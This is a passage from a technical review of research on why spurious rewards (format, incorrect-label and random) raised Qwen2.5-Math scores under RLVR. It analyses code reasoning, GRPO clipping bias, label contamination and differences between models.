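The number of updates multiplied by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far a run moves the model. By this measure, Zhu and Kang's whole run would move the model a quarter as far as the original run at the lower learning rate, and two and a half times as far at the higher one.

The gap also depends on the length of the run. The wrong-label model peaked near step 200 and then declined, while the model trained on correct labels kept improving until about step 600. Zhu and Kang trained all three models for the full 600 steps, so some of the 8.5 to 10 points comes from the wrong-label model's decline over the last 400 steps, and stopping near its peak would have given a smaller gap. At the higher learning rate, step 200 corresponds to nearly as much training as Shao and colleagues' full run, so they may have stopped before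 their own wrong-label model got worse. The rise and fall also fits the idea that matching a wrong label helps only until the model reliably finishes its answers.

The retraining used a single update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Any part of the original incorrect-label gain that came from clipping is therefore missing, and comparing the two results directly would wrongly attribute that loss to the removal of correct labels.

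A direct comparison between the original 15,300 labels and the verified 12,769, with everything else the same, is missing. Zhu and Kang mainly compare against correct labels, the format reward and the untrained model, so the effect of the contamination has to be inferred across two papers. On MATH-500, the original wrong-label run ended 5 points below the ground-truth run, and the retrained one about 9 below. At face value, the contamination accounts for around 4 points. Zhu and Kang's mixing experiment suggests a smaller effect. If the loss grows roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels, replacing the last 16.4% of correct labels with wrong ones should lower the score by only about 1.5 points.

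### What is left of the original claim

Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings of robustness to noise "invalid". That is fair for the claim that a model can learn nearly as well from entirely wrong labels as from correct ones, because some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. With labels verified as wrong, the gap on MATH-500 is 9 points, or 45 questions, which is well beyond the sampling error.

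The weaker claim, that scores can rise under a reward that is never given for a right answer, probably still holds. If Zhu and Kang's correct-label model scored roughly 78.5%, as Shao and colleagues' did, the wrong-label model scored around 70%. That would be 20 points above the original starting score of 49.4%, but only about 5 points above the 64.3% that the untrained model gets in a better evaluation setup, and about level with the 69.0% it gets with no template. A better prompt could therefore account for nearly all of the gain.

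*Reasoning or Memorization?* is the closest thing to an independent replication, and its results support the same conclusion. It used the same majority-vote design for incorrect labels and tested it on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen before. Only accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond what it could do before reinforcement learning.

Shao and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the audit. They dropped the incorrect-label figure from their abstract before the audit came out, so that revision was not a response. In the lay summary of their conference version, they still state that scores can appear to rise when rewards are incorrect. That wording remains defensible because it does not compare the gain with the gain from correct labels.

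Other groups can now settle most of this with little new work. Zhu and Kang have released the verified label set, the trained models and the training scripts, according to *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a post from Bridgewater, the investment firm whose AI lab partly sponsored the research. The scripts should show which learning rate Zhu and Kang used. Rescoring the released wrong-label model and the untrained model, with both greedy decoding and sampling, would answer the single-attempt question without new training.

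## Reasoning in code as a rival explanation

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers a maths question by writing a Python program, although it cannot run it. Shao and colleagues found that it did this more often after training with a format reward or with incorrect labels. They also found that, before training, its answers were right about twice as often when it wrote code as when it wrote only prose. They suggest that both rewards helped largely by strengthening habits the model already had, with code as the clearest example.

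### Python without a computer

For the earlier question about the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model states the distance formula, writes a short program that ends with a print command, and then writes what the program would print, 10.816653826391969. This answer is correct to 14 decimal places, and the model produced it one token at a time, like any other text. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning.

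The program doesn't supply the final answer, though. After the output, the model simplifies √117 to 3√13 by ordinary algebra and gives that as its answer. In another example from Shao and colleagues, the model converts a point to polar coordinates in prose before writing a program to confirm the result. They count any response that contains the string "python" as code reasoning, so the measure includes programs added after the model has already solved the problem.

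By this measure, the untrained model used code on 325 of the 500 MATH-500 questions, or 65.0%. It was right on 60.9% of those and on 28.0% of the 175 that it answered only in prose. Shao and colleagues also print 35.0% for prose in one table, and 64% against 29% in an appendix, but only the first pair reproduces the overall score:

$$0.650 \times 60.9\% + 0.350 \times 28.0\% = 49.4\%$$

Whether the model writes code depends partly on how the question is worded. Asked for 999, 998, 1000 and 100 in base six, it wrote a program each time and got all but 999 right, predicting the output as 4323 instead of 4343. When Shao and colleagues asked how to write 999, 998 or 100 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, which is the same problem, the model worked in prose and got only 100 wrong. They conjecture that the model saw many maths solutions with code in its original training and writes code when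 a question resembles them. These few examples can't establish that, but they suggest that the two styles are alternatives the model already has.

### Which questions changed style

Under every reward except the random one, the share of responses using code rose to around 90% within the first 15 training steps. With the random reward it rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6%. At step 150, it was 93% with the format reward and 86% with the incorrect labels. With the ground-truth reward it later fell to 47%, while accuracy kept improving.

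Shao and colleagues grouped the 500 test questions by the reasoning style the model used before training and at step 150. The counts of new correct answers below are calculated from the group sizes and accuracies they reported.

| Style before → after | Format: questions | Format: accuracy | Net new correct | Incorrect label: questions | Incorrect label: accuracy | Net new correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
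| Prose → code | 152 | 23.7% → 78.3% | +83 | 129 | 22.5% → 77.5% | +71 |
| Code → code | 314 | 60.8% → 67.5% | +21 | 301 | 60.5% → 69.8% | +28 |
| Prose → prose | 23 | 56.5% → 91.3% | +8 | 46 | 43.5% → 82.6% | +18 |
| Code → prose | 11 | 63.6% → 45.5% | −2 | 24 | 66.7% → 83.3% | +4 |
| All | 500 | 49.4% → 71.4% | +110 | 500 | 49.4% → 73.6% | +121 |

(Their chart prints 56 for the questions that stayed in prose under incorrect labels, but only 46 fits the other totals.)

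Questions where the model switched from prose to code accounted for 83 of the format reward's 110 net new correct answers, or about 75%. Under incorrect labels, they accounted for 71 of 121, or 59%. Shao and colleagues report an average share of 58.3% across all five rewards. The share ranged from 25% for the ground-truth reward to 82% for the random one, and it tended to be higher for rewards that carried less information about correct answers.

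### What this does to the extraction explanation

The breakdown makes it hard to believe that the format reward only repaired answer extraction. On the 152 questions where the model switched from prose to code, the grader had marked 36 of the untrained model's prose responses correct and 116 wrong. If the gain came only from recovered answers, at least 83 of those 116 responses would have had to contain a correct answer that the grader couldn't read. Lyu's more lenient rescoring found almost no such answers on MATH-500, at least among the responses where it could find any answer.

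A broader version of the explanation is still possible. The untrained model's prose may often have looped or run out of space, making responses with code more likely to finish. About 105 of the model's 500 responses had no parsable answer. If all of those were prose, only about 70 prose responses had parsable answers, and 49 of them (70%) were correct, a higher rate than for code. If the unparsable responses were instead spread evenly over both styles, parsable prose answers were correct only about 35% of the time, and code has a real advantage.

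Shao and colleagues report parsability and style separately, so their figures are consistent with either case. A table showing how many responses of each style had a parsable answer would do more to settle this than another training run.

### The 175 questions that began in prose

The other rewards are a useful comparison because the model still answered very different numbers of these questions in prose after training on each of them. The figures here are sums across the groups that Shao and colleagues report.

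| Reward, at step 150 | Moved to code, of the 175 prose questions | Correct among the 175 | Correct among the 325 that began in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 49 (28%) | 198 (61%) |
| Ground truth | 72 | 147 (84%) | 244 (75%) |
| Majority vote | 119 | 146 (83%) | 236 (73%) |
| Format | 152 | 140 (80%) | 217 (67%) |
| Incorrect label | 129 | 138 (79%) | 230 (71%) |
| Random | 142 | 129 (74%) | 196 (60%) |

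Each reward added 80 to 98 correct answers on the 175 questions, even though the share that the model switched to code ranged from 41% to 87%. Under the ground-truth reward, the model still answered 103 of the questions in prose, and its accuracy on those rose from 28.2% to 88.3%. So it could do well on most of these questions without code, as long as it avoided whatever was wrong with its original prose responses.

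The table also shows that after training with any of the five rewards, the model scored higher on the questions it had first answered in prose than on those it had first answered in code. The prose questions therefore seem to have been easier. So although the model chose which questions to answer in prose, their difficulty can't explain why it first scored only 28.0% on them, compared with 60.9% on the ones it answered in code. Failure to finish is a plausible reason.

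The ground-truth comparison is confounded because that reward may also have taught the model to reason better in prose. Shao and colleagues explain the late fall in code use this way. Under the format reward, only 23 questions stayed in prose throughout, too few to show how much that reward improves prose reasoning on its own.

There is also a more cautious way to calculate how much the change of style contributed. Suppose each style had kept its original accuracy and only the mix had changed. Under the format reward, the share of code rose from 65.0% to 93.2%, which gives

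$$(0.932 - 0.650) \times (60.9 - 28.0) = 9.3 \text{ points}$$

of a 22.0-point gain, or 42%. For incorrect labels the same sum gives 6.9 of 24.2 points, or 29%. These shares are about half of those in the first breakdown, because the first breakdown credits the switch with the entire improvement on every question that switched. Neither calculation is wrong. The first includes whatever else improved on those questions, while the second leaves out the possibility that code suited them unusually well.

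Accuracy also rose within each style. After format training, the model was right on 71% of its code responses and 76% of its prose responses. After incorrect-label training, the figures were 72% and 83%. Code no longer had the advantage it had at the start, though the few questions the model still answered in prose may have been ones that suited prose.

### Forcing code

Selection is less of a problem if the model has to use code on every question. Shao and colleagues forced its responses to begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose by 15.0 points, from 49.4% to 64.4%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version gained 24.2 points. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points, so it doesn't help every model. That model's code was already less accurate than its prose.

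The 15-point gain is about what the code explanation predicts. If the model had used code on every question with its usual 60.9% accuracy, the gain would have been 11.5 points, and the difference is within the uncertainty of a 500-question test. If the sentence made no difference to the 325 questions the model already answered in code, its accuracy on the other 175 must have risen from 28% to about 71%. That improvement is most of what format training achieved on those questions.

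But two ordinary prompts from other research groups work about as well without mentioning Python, and the meaningless Latin passage works better. Perhaps those prompts also lead the model to write code. If they don't, the Python sentence may help mainly because it changes how the response begins. Shao and colleagues compare the prompts' accuracy and parsability but not how often each leads to code, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

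They also trained the model with ground-truth, format and random rewards, starting from several of these prompts. Runs from three of the prompts, including Qwen's default and one of the two ordinary prompts, started at different scores but ended at similar ones. They conjecture that training can usually bring out whatever a prompt can. If so, prompting and format training largely produce the same gain, which would explain why format training adds much less when the starting prompt is better.

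### Paying for the word "python"

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded a response if and only if it contained the string "python". A model could earn this reward by mentioning the word, without boxing an answer or even giving one. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its responses, and its MATH-500 score rose by at least as much as it had with the forced opening. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math model also improved, while models from other families gained little.

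The covariance identity shows why this can work. Let c be 1 if a response contains code and 0 if not, and let a be the accuracy of each style. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c, m) = P(c)\,\bigl(1 - P(c)\bigr)\,(a_{\text{code}} - a_{\text{prose}})$$

With the figures for the untrained model, this is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.329 = 0.075. The same calculation for a format reward, using the 78.9% of responses that were parsable, gives 0.104. Both figures are rough because they treat the 500 questions as one. The sign depends on the accuracy gap, so the same reward should lower the accuracy of a model whose code is worse than its prose.

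Rewarding code is thus similar to rewarding boxed answers, since both reward a visible feature that happens to accompany correct answers. The resulting gain is scaffolding even when the model actually solves more problems.

The identity also suggests that a format reward would increase code use if the model's code responses contained a box more often than its prose responses did. That would be likely if the prose often ran on without finishing. Incorrect labels could favour code for a similar reason, because a response has to reach an answer before it can match a label. Random rewards favour neither style, so the rise in code use under them must come from the training algorithm or from chance.

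### Banning it

To test whether the gains depended on code, Shao and colleagues changed each reward so that a response had to meet the original condition and also avoid the string "python". They show roughly the first 60 steps of each run.

| Reward combined with the ban | Effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| Format | No longer improves the score |
| Incorrect label | Same gain on MATH-500, smaller gains on AMC and AIME |
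| Ground truth | Still improves the score |

The smaller Qwen2.5-Math model followed the same overall pattern.

This is the best evidence that code mattered for the format reward, but it isn't decisive. Besides stopping the model from raising its score by using code, the ban weakens the link between reward and correctness. Code responses contained 198 of the untrained model's 247 correct answers, about 80%, and the combined reward treats all of them as failures. The pooled covariance between reward and correctness falls from 0.104 to somewhere between −0.075 and +0.029, depending on how many prose responses had a readable box. Most of the initial push toward correct answers should therefore disappear whether code causes correct answers or only tends to accompany them.

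The incorrect-label result is harder to explain by code reasoning, because the gain on MATH-500 remained even when code responses could not earn the reward. Shao and colleagues infer that other useful habits, such as less repetition, can emerge without code. The gains on AMC and AIME shrank, which suggests that code helped somewhat on harder problems, although AIME has too few problems to support a firm conclusion.

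Incorrect labels may have kept working under the ban, when the format reward didn't, because having to match a label taught the model to finish its prose properly. Another possible explanation is the contamination that Zhu and Kang found. Shao and colleagues themselves note in their slides on the work that a few labels were variants of correct answers that the extractor had missed. Such labels would still reward some correct prose solutions under the ban.

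Repeating the ban with Zhu and Kang's verified wrong labels would distinguish these explanations. If the gain disappeared, the contamination probably produced it. Reporting how much code the model still wrote during the ban would also help, since the published curves show only accuracy, and a reward that is rarely given may do little to change a strong tendency.

### Repetition, a second habit

Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo models do, and that responses with code often avoid this repetition. Their reward against repetition, described earlier, improved both Qwen2.5-Math models even though it doesn't depend on Python use, boxed formatting or the answer given.

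Rewarding code and penalizing repetition both improve the same models, and a single mechanism could account for this. A response stuck in a loop may never reach an answer, and the model could escape the loop by writing either a program with a clear beginning and end or prose that doesn't repeat itself. This would explain why prose recovered so well under the ground-truth reward. It would also fit Xin and colleagues' format runs, in which repetitive outputs cleared up during the same early stage that produced most of the gain.

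Finishing more often probably doesn't fully explain the advantage of reasoning in code. A model may also make fewer mistakes when it writes out the steps of a base conversion as a program than when it writes them in a paragraph, and the experiments so far can't separate the two effects. A fairer test would have the untrained model answer every question several times in each style, then compare accuracy among only the responses that finish.

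### A rival reading and a test on logic puzzles

Code use and accuracy could also rise together because training undoes the effect of a bad prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the random and incorrect-label runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found clear gains on MATH-500. The trained model's score was close to what the untrained model achieves with greedy decoding and no template around the question. The paper therefore attributes most of the gain to adaptation to the template, and the underlying ability partly to memorization of the test. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model gained very little from the same training, as one would expect if it had already adapted to the template.

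*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memory as the explanation, attributing the effect to shortcuts that RLVR activates. Shao and colleagues' results on altered base-six questions are some evidence against pure recall, since the model used the same method on new numbers and usually got them right. But base conversion is a routine procedure, so a few successes with it are weak evidence about the other questions. The two accounts are also compatible, since a model could remember a code solution from its original training and be more likely to reproduce it once later training has weakened the effect of the template.

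Later evidence from outside mathematics comes from *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which counted code use before and after reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ground-truth reward reduced code use, much as it had in mathematics, while format and random rewards did not change it significantly. More tellingly, faulty rewards helped a Llama model on two of the tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, although it almost never wrote code on them before or after training. The few cases of code seem to come from puzzles that ask for the answer in a code block.

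Faulty rewards can therefore produce gains without code reasoning. Code reasoning could still explain the gains in Qwen2.5-Math, since a different model on different tasks may have had some other habit for training to strengthen. Shao and colleagues never claimed that code was the whole explanation, and in their June 2025 text they called it an illuminating case study. A member of the team gives it more weight in the Interconnects blog post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, writing that much of what RLVR does for these Qwen models is to make them use their code reasoning more.

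The ICML lay summary more carefully describes the Python style as correlated with better scores and says that strengthening it can raise them without teaching new reasoning skills. The breakdown supports that wording for both rewards. For the format reward, the ban adds some evidence that the model needed code to improve. For incorrect labels, the ban is evidence against this, at least on MATH-500, where the model gained just as much when code earned no reward.

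## What the training algorithm adds without any information

Random rewards, assigned by coin flip, contain no information about a response, so they are a useful control for the format and incorrect-label rewards. If random rewards reliably raise scores, the training algorithm must be the cause. If scores rise in some runs and fall in others, chance is a more likely cause.

Shao and colleagues gave each rollout a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001. All four settings eventually raised MATH-500 accuracy by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one question in a batch of 64 had a rewarded rollout.

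Rewards assigned by coin flip penalise as many correct responses as they reward, on average, so the fact that most rewarded responses are correct doesn't explain why random rewards work. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, coin flips reward six correct and two wrong responses on average and penalise the same number of each, so the effects cancel.

### Why the average push should be zero

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. Coin flips treat all G rollouts alike, so each has the same expected advantage:

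$$G \cdot \mathbb{E}[A] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\Bigr] = 0$$

Dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the advantages, so it can't create a bias here.

Let R be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the rollout. If the advantage is independent of R, then without clipping the token's expected gradient is the expected advantage times the average gradient of R. The expected advantage is zero, so the expected gradient is also zero. Independence is a reasonable assumption in Shao and colleagues' setup, because their eight updates per batch use each rollout only once. Before a rollout is used, only the coin flips for other rollouts have affected its tokens' probabilities, provided that each group stays together in one update.

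### What clipping leaves behind

For each token, GRPO maximises

$$\min\bigl(RA,\; \mathrm{clip}(R,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is 0.2. If A is positive, the minimum stops growing once R passes 1.2, so the gradient there is zero. If A is negative, the minimum stops changing once R falls below 0.8. Everywhere else, the gradient is A∇R, where ∇R is the direction that raises the token's probability.

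Let μ be the average of the positive advantages, counting the others as zero. Since the expected advantage is zero, the negative advantages contribute −μ. Averaging over the coin flips gives:

| Ratio R | Gradient if A > 0 | Gradient if A < 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | A∇R | 0 | +μ∇R |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | A∇R | A∇R | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | A∇R | −μ∇R |

(In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues print the condition for a non-zero gradient with a negative advantage as R < 1 − ε. It should be R > 1 − ε, which is what their later steps use.)

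Clipping pulls a token's probability back whenever it has moved too far in either direction. For coin-flip rewards with 16 rollouts, μ is about 0.48.

Shao and colleagues illustrate why clipping favours tokens that are already likely. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore pull the token up if it falls below 0.68 but can never pull it down. A token with probability 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping starts to pull it down after a rise of only 0.004.

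The rare token is also pulled upward when its probability falls below 0.016, but the downward pull above the upper limit has a larger effect on average. The upper limit is closer in log-odds, the scale on which a model adjusts its token scores (0.19 away, compared with 0.23 for the lower limit), so equal random movements cross it sooner. The pull is also about 1.5 times as strong at the upper limit, because ∇R is proportional to R. On average, probability therefore shifts from rare tokens to likely ones.

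The model should then do more of what it already usually does, including writing code. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the tokens in the rollouts rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

### Training with clipping turned off

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways: deleting it from the loss, enlarging each update to use all 1,024 rollouts, and cutting the batch to 8 questions. The last two leave only one update per batch. R is still exactly 1 at that update, so nothing is clipped.

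Across several random seeds, runs with clipping improved consistently, while runs without it showed no meaningful improvement on average. This supports the derivation, but when clipping was deleted from the loss, individual results varied enormously and some runs reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so their stability is weaker evidence than it appears.

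A model can change even when the average gradient is zero, because each update uses a finite number of random rewards, which can by chance favour one habit over another. Shao and colleagues suggest that this noise occasionally reinforces a useful pattern.

### Algorithms that stayed flat

In *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare training algorithms on the same 7B Qwen maths model. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's own reward, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true policy gradient. REBEL approximates a natural policy gradient by regression. With both algorithms, performance stayed flat under random rewards and improved only with ground-truth rewards.

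GRPO and PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping, could considerably improve or worsen performance. GRPO improved the model on one seed and made it worse on another. These two runs are more consistent with a noisy algorithm than with one that reliably helps.

A much simpler test shows the bias more clearly. Oertell and colleagues used a two-armed bandit, a choice between two actions, with the same average reward for both. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, showed no such preference. The test involves no language or mathematics, so the bias must come from the algorithm.

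They blame shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. Clipping is the more likely cause, because normalisation leaves the expected advantage of a random reward at zero. Comparing GRPO with and without clipping would test this better than comparing it with RLOO and REBEL, which also differ from GRPO in other ways.

### The dispute over clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, made that comparison and got nearly the opposite result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with coin-flip rewards, using almost the same settings as Shao and colleagues. Runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. They also tried stricter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% regardless of the limit.

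Chen and colleagues suggest that a difference in prompts may help explain the conflicting results, because they believe Shao and colleagues left out the instruction to box the answer. But Shao and colleagues say they used Qwen's default system prompt, which contains that instruction, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

Chance may explain part of the shift towards code. Suppose chance alone moved a habit's share of responses to 0% or 100% in each run, without changing the average share across runs. A habit that started at 65%, as code did in this model, would then take over in 65% of runs. Even without any bias, the probability that at least five of six runs moved towards the habit would be about one in three.

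#### A theorem about size

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that clipping is too weak to matter. For a rollout of L tokens, they compare the unclipped objective with the amount that upper clipping changes it:

$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{L} R_t A, \qquad C = \sum_{t:\,R_t > 1+\varepsilon} (1+\varepsilon-R_t)\,A$$

They then derive a lower bound on the ratio of N's average size to C's. In their runs, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. With a typical clipping rate of 0.1% and 16 rollouts of 4,096 tokens, the bound is about 17. They conclude that clipping bias provides no meaningful learning signal.

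The theorem compares sizes, but direction matters more here. Coin flips make the unclipped term point in random directions. Over n equal updates, random pushes typically add up in proportion to √n, while a steady push adds up in proportion to n. Shao and colleagues' run made 2,400 updates, so a steady push could outweigh the noise even if it were up to about 49 times smaller. The theorem shows only that the ratio of the two sizes is at least 17, so either effect could be larger overall. This rough calculation favors clipping because it assumes that clipping's effect always points the same way.

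#### Less varied outputs

Both groups agree that clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily under random rewards with clipping and rose without it. They also derived that, with only two possible responses, an unclipped random update raises entropy on average if the more likely response has a probability above 82.4%, and lowers it otherwise. By their more general measure, the model's outputs were skewed enough for entropy to rise on 358 of 500 training questions.

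Chen and colleagues deny that lower entropy itself causes higher accuracy. When they trained the model on harder questions from past AIME contests, clipping still reduced entropy, but accuracy fluctuated without improving much. In some unclipped runs, accuracy improved while entropy rose. These results are good evidence against a general rule that more predictable models are more accurate, but weaker evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation, under which concentrating probability on the model's favoured habits helps only if those habits are good. Shao and colleagues kept that explanation in their revised abstract, two months after Chen and colleagues' paper.

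Clipping also helps keep training stable, which is its usual purpose. Without clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy collapsed.

#### An alternative based on accuracy

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already accurate. Suppose n of G rollouts are correct. A perfect reward would give the correct ones a total of n(G − n)/G above the group average. The damage Δ is how far the random reward falls short of that total:

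$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

When 8 of 16 responses are correct, the expected damage is 4, with a standard deviation of 1. When 14 are correct, the expected damage falls to 1.75 and the standard deviation to 0.66, which explains why accurate models have steadier training curves.

Steadier training alone doesn't explain why the scores of models trained with random rewards should rise. The expected damage from the randomness exactly cancels the push that a perfect reward would have given, so a random reward's average push towards correct answers is zero at every accuracy.

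Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that accuracy during training isn't the whole explanation. They trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model, one from the end of its main pre-training and the other from slightly later. Both were trained on identical saved rollouts with identical random rewards, so the same wrong answers happened to be rewarded for each. When the rollouts came from the later checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7.

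Their averages can also be misleading. With the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the later one gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, but nearly all of that came from one run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average.

### How much of the format and incorrect-label gains this explains

Format and incorrect-label rewards depend on the response, so their expected gradients are not zero even without clipping. For example, if 79% of responses contain a box, the format reward gives boxed responses an expected advantage of about +0.5 and unboxed ones about −1.9. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the checking program accepts, including wrong answers.

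Clipping can therefore explain only part of these gains. Xin and colleagues got their format gains almost entirely without clipping, and Zhu and Kang apparently did the same with verified wrong labels. Format and incorrect-label rewards also worked faster than random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments, as one would expect if the rewards themselves caused most of the early improvement.

Different rewards can strengthen the same habits, so their gains overlap, and subtracting the random reward's gain from another reward's gain does not isolate what the other reward contributes. For the format reward, the subtraction gives 13.8 − 21.4 = −7.6 points, even though that reward helps.

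Another experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that output format may be one of those habits. They replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to show reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Under random rewards, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they replaced the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could learn to follow the instruction without seeing any problems in training, though better formatting may not account for the whole rise.

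Clipping also acts on larger advantages under a random reward than under a format reward. The average size of an advantage is 0.97 with coin-flip rewards but about 0.31 with a format reward at 95% compliance, because all the responses in many groups then get the same reward. Estimates of how much clipping contributes to the format gain could therefore be too high if they come from a random-reward run.

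Researchers could measure clipping's share of the gain directly by repeating the format and incorrect-label runs with clipping removed from the loss and everything else unchanged, including the eight updates per batch. The incorrect-label run should use Zhu and Kang's verified wrong labels. The drop in each run's average gain would be clipping's contribution.

A matched random run would help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training algorithm. At each step, it would give each group the same number of rewards as the corresponding group in the format or incorrect-label run, but assign them to rollouts at random. The advantages would then have the same sizes but no connection to the responses. If the original run still did better, the difference would come from what its reward favoured.

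Each version would need many seeds because unclipped training is erratic. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference in mean score between versions would have a standard error of 2.9 points with six runs per version and 1.8 points with sixteen.

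## Why the effect depends on the model and the test

Format and incorrect-label rewards both improved the Qwen models in Shao and colleagues' experiments but nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. Clipping alone can't explain this difference, because GRPO clips every model's updates by the same rule. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions, so almost any training could lead it to recall the answers. A rival explanation is that Qwen was already good at maths, and that faulty rewards can help any model on tasks it can nearly do.

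### Eight other models

Shao and colleagues repeated their runs on two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models and two versions of OLMo 2. One of the OLMo versions, OLMo2-7B-SFT, had already been trained to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). The table leaves out the two Llama base models.

| Model | MATH-500 before training | Responses with code | Effect of format and incorrect-label rewards |
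|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92.2% | Clear gains from both |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | None | Clear gains from both |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | None | Roughly flat |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 98.0% | Lower with both |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | None | Little or no gain, often a loss |
| Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8% | None | Little or no gain, often a loss |

*Mirage or Method?* found the same difference between Qwen and Llama with a different training algorithm, DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.8% to 55.3% with a format reward and to 57.0% with incorrect labels. Both gains were about half the 30.2 points it gained with correct rewards. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 32.5% to 31.5% with the format reward and to 26.4% with incorrect labels. However, correct rewards raised its score by only 6.1 points, so it had little to gain from this training.

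Some of the difference probably comes from the prompts. Shao and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-Math models a system prompt that asks for a boxed answer, but gave the other models only the question. Qwen2.5-1.5B's starting score of 3.0% probably understates its mathematical ability, since Prabhudesai and colleagues measured 54.8% for the instruction-tuned version. A model that can solve problems but doesn't give its answers in the expected format can gain a lot just by learning that format.

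The same reasoning doesn't work for OLMo2-7B, which also started very low but improved only with correct rewards. If the checker accepts only boxed answers, every response that earns the ground-truth reward also earns the format reward, so a shortage of boxed answers can't explain why the format run stayed flat while the ground-truth run improved. Perhaps the model already boxed most of its answers and got them wrong.

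Format rewards can also work on models other than Qwen. Xin and colleagues got large gains with DeepSeek-Math-7B and with a model built on Llama 3.1, both of which began with low scores. The result for incorrect labels is more specific to Qwen, at least in mathematics.

Shao and colleagues conjecture that models from the same family respond alike because they share similar pre-training data. In their tests, models that had already gone through reinforcement learning improved very little with nearly any reward.

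### Good code, bad code and no code

Shao and colleagues attribute the differences to how well each model reasons in code. The Qwen2.5-Math models are more accurate when they use code. Shao and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT "Bad-Code" models because they almost always write code but are less accurate when they do. They call the remaining models "No-Code".

| Bad-Code model | Accuracy with code | Accuracy in prose | Prose responses out of 500 |
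|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9% | 61.5% | 39 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.0% | 40.0% | 10 |

The last column is calculated from the share of responses with code. The comparison for OLMo2-7B-SFT is very weak because 40.0% represents only four correct answers out of 10 responses.

The Python ban described earlier is better evidence. Without the ban, OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with both the format and incorrect-label rewards. With it, the model gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with incorrect labels. Shao and colleagues think the ban helped because it discouraged the model from writing Python, which was hurting its performance.

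Even such a rare style could take over under GRPO. If 2% of responses are in prose, about 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one. When a single response in a group earns the combined reward, it gets an advantage of +3.87. With the accuracies in the table, the covariance identity gives a push on accuracy from favouring prose of only 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.19 = 0.004 at first, rising to 0.048 once half the responses are in prose. The ordinary format reward did not favour prose, and OLMo2-7B-SFT reduced its use of code only under the ground-truth and majority-vote rewards.

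Training with incorrect labels made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code and Qwen2.5-7B write less. Each model moved towards the style in which it was more accurate, even though correct answers, as judged by the grading program, were never rewarded. One likely reason is that only finished responses can match a label. Across the rewards that changed how Qwen2.5-7B reasoned, 93.9% of its accuracy gain came from questions where it switched from code to prose.

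The grouping still doesn't predict which models benefit. Neither Qwen2.5-1.5B nor OLMo2-7B wrote code, but Qwen2.5-1.5B gained from both rewards and OLMo2-7B gained from neither. Of the two Bad-Code models, one likewise gained from both and the other from neither. In the abstract they revised in 2026, Shao and colleagues claim more broadly that the presence of habits worth amplifying is "highly model-dependent", with code as one example.

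### Finishing a question from a fragment

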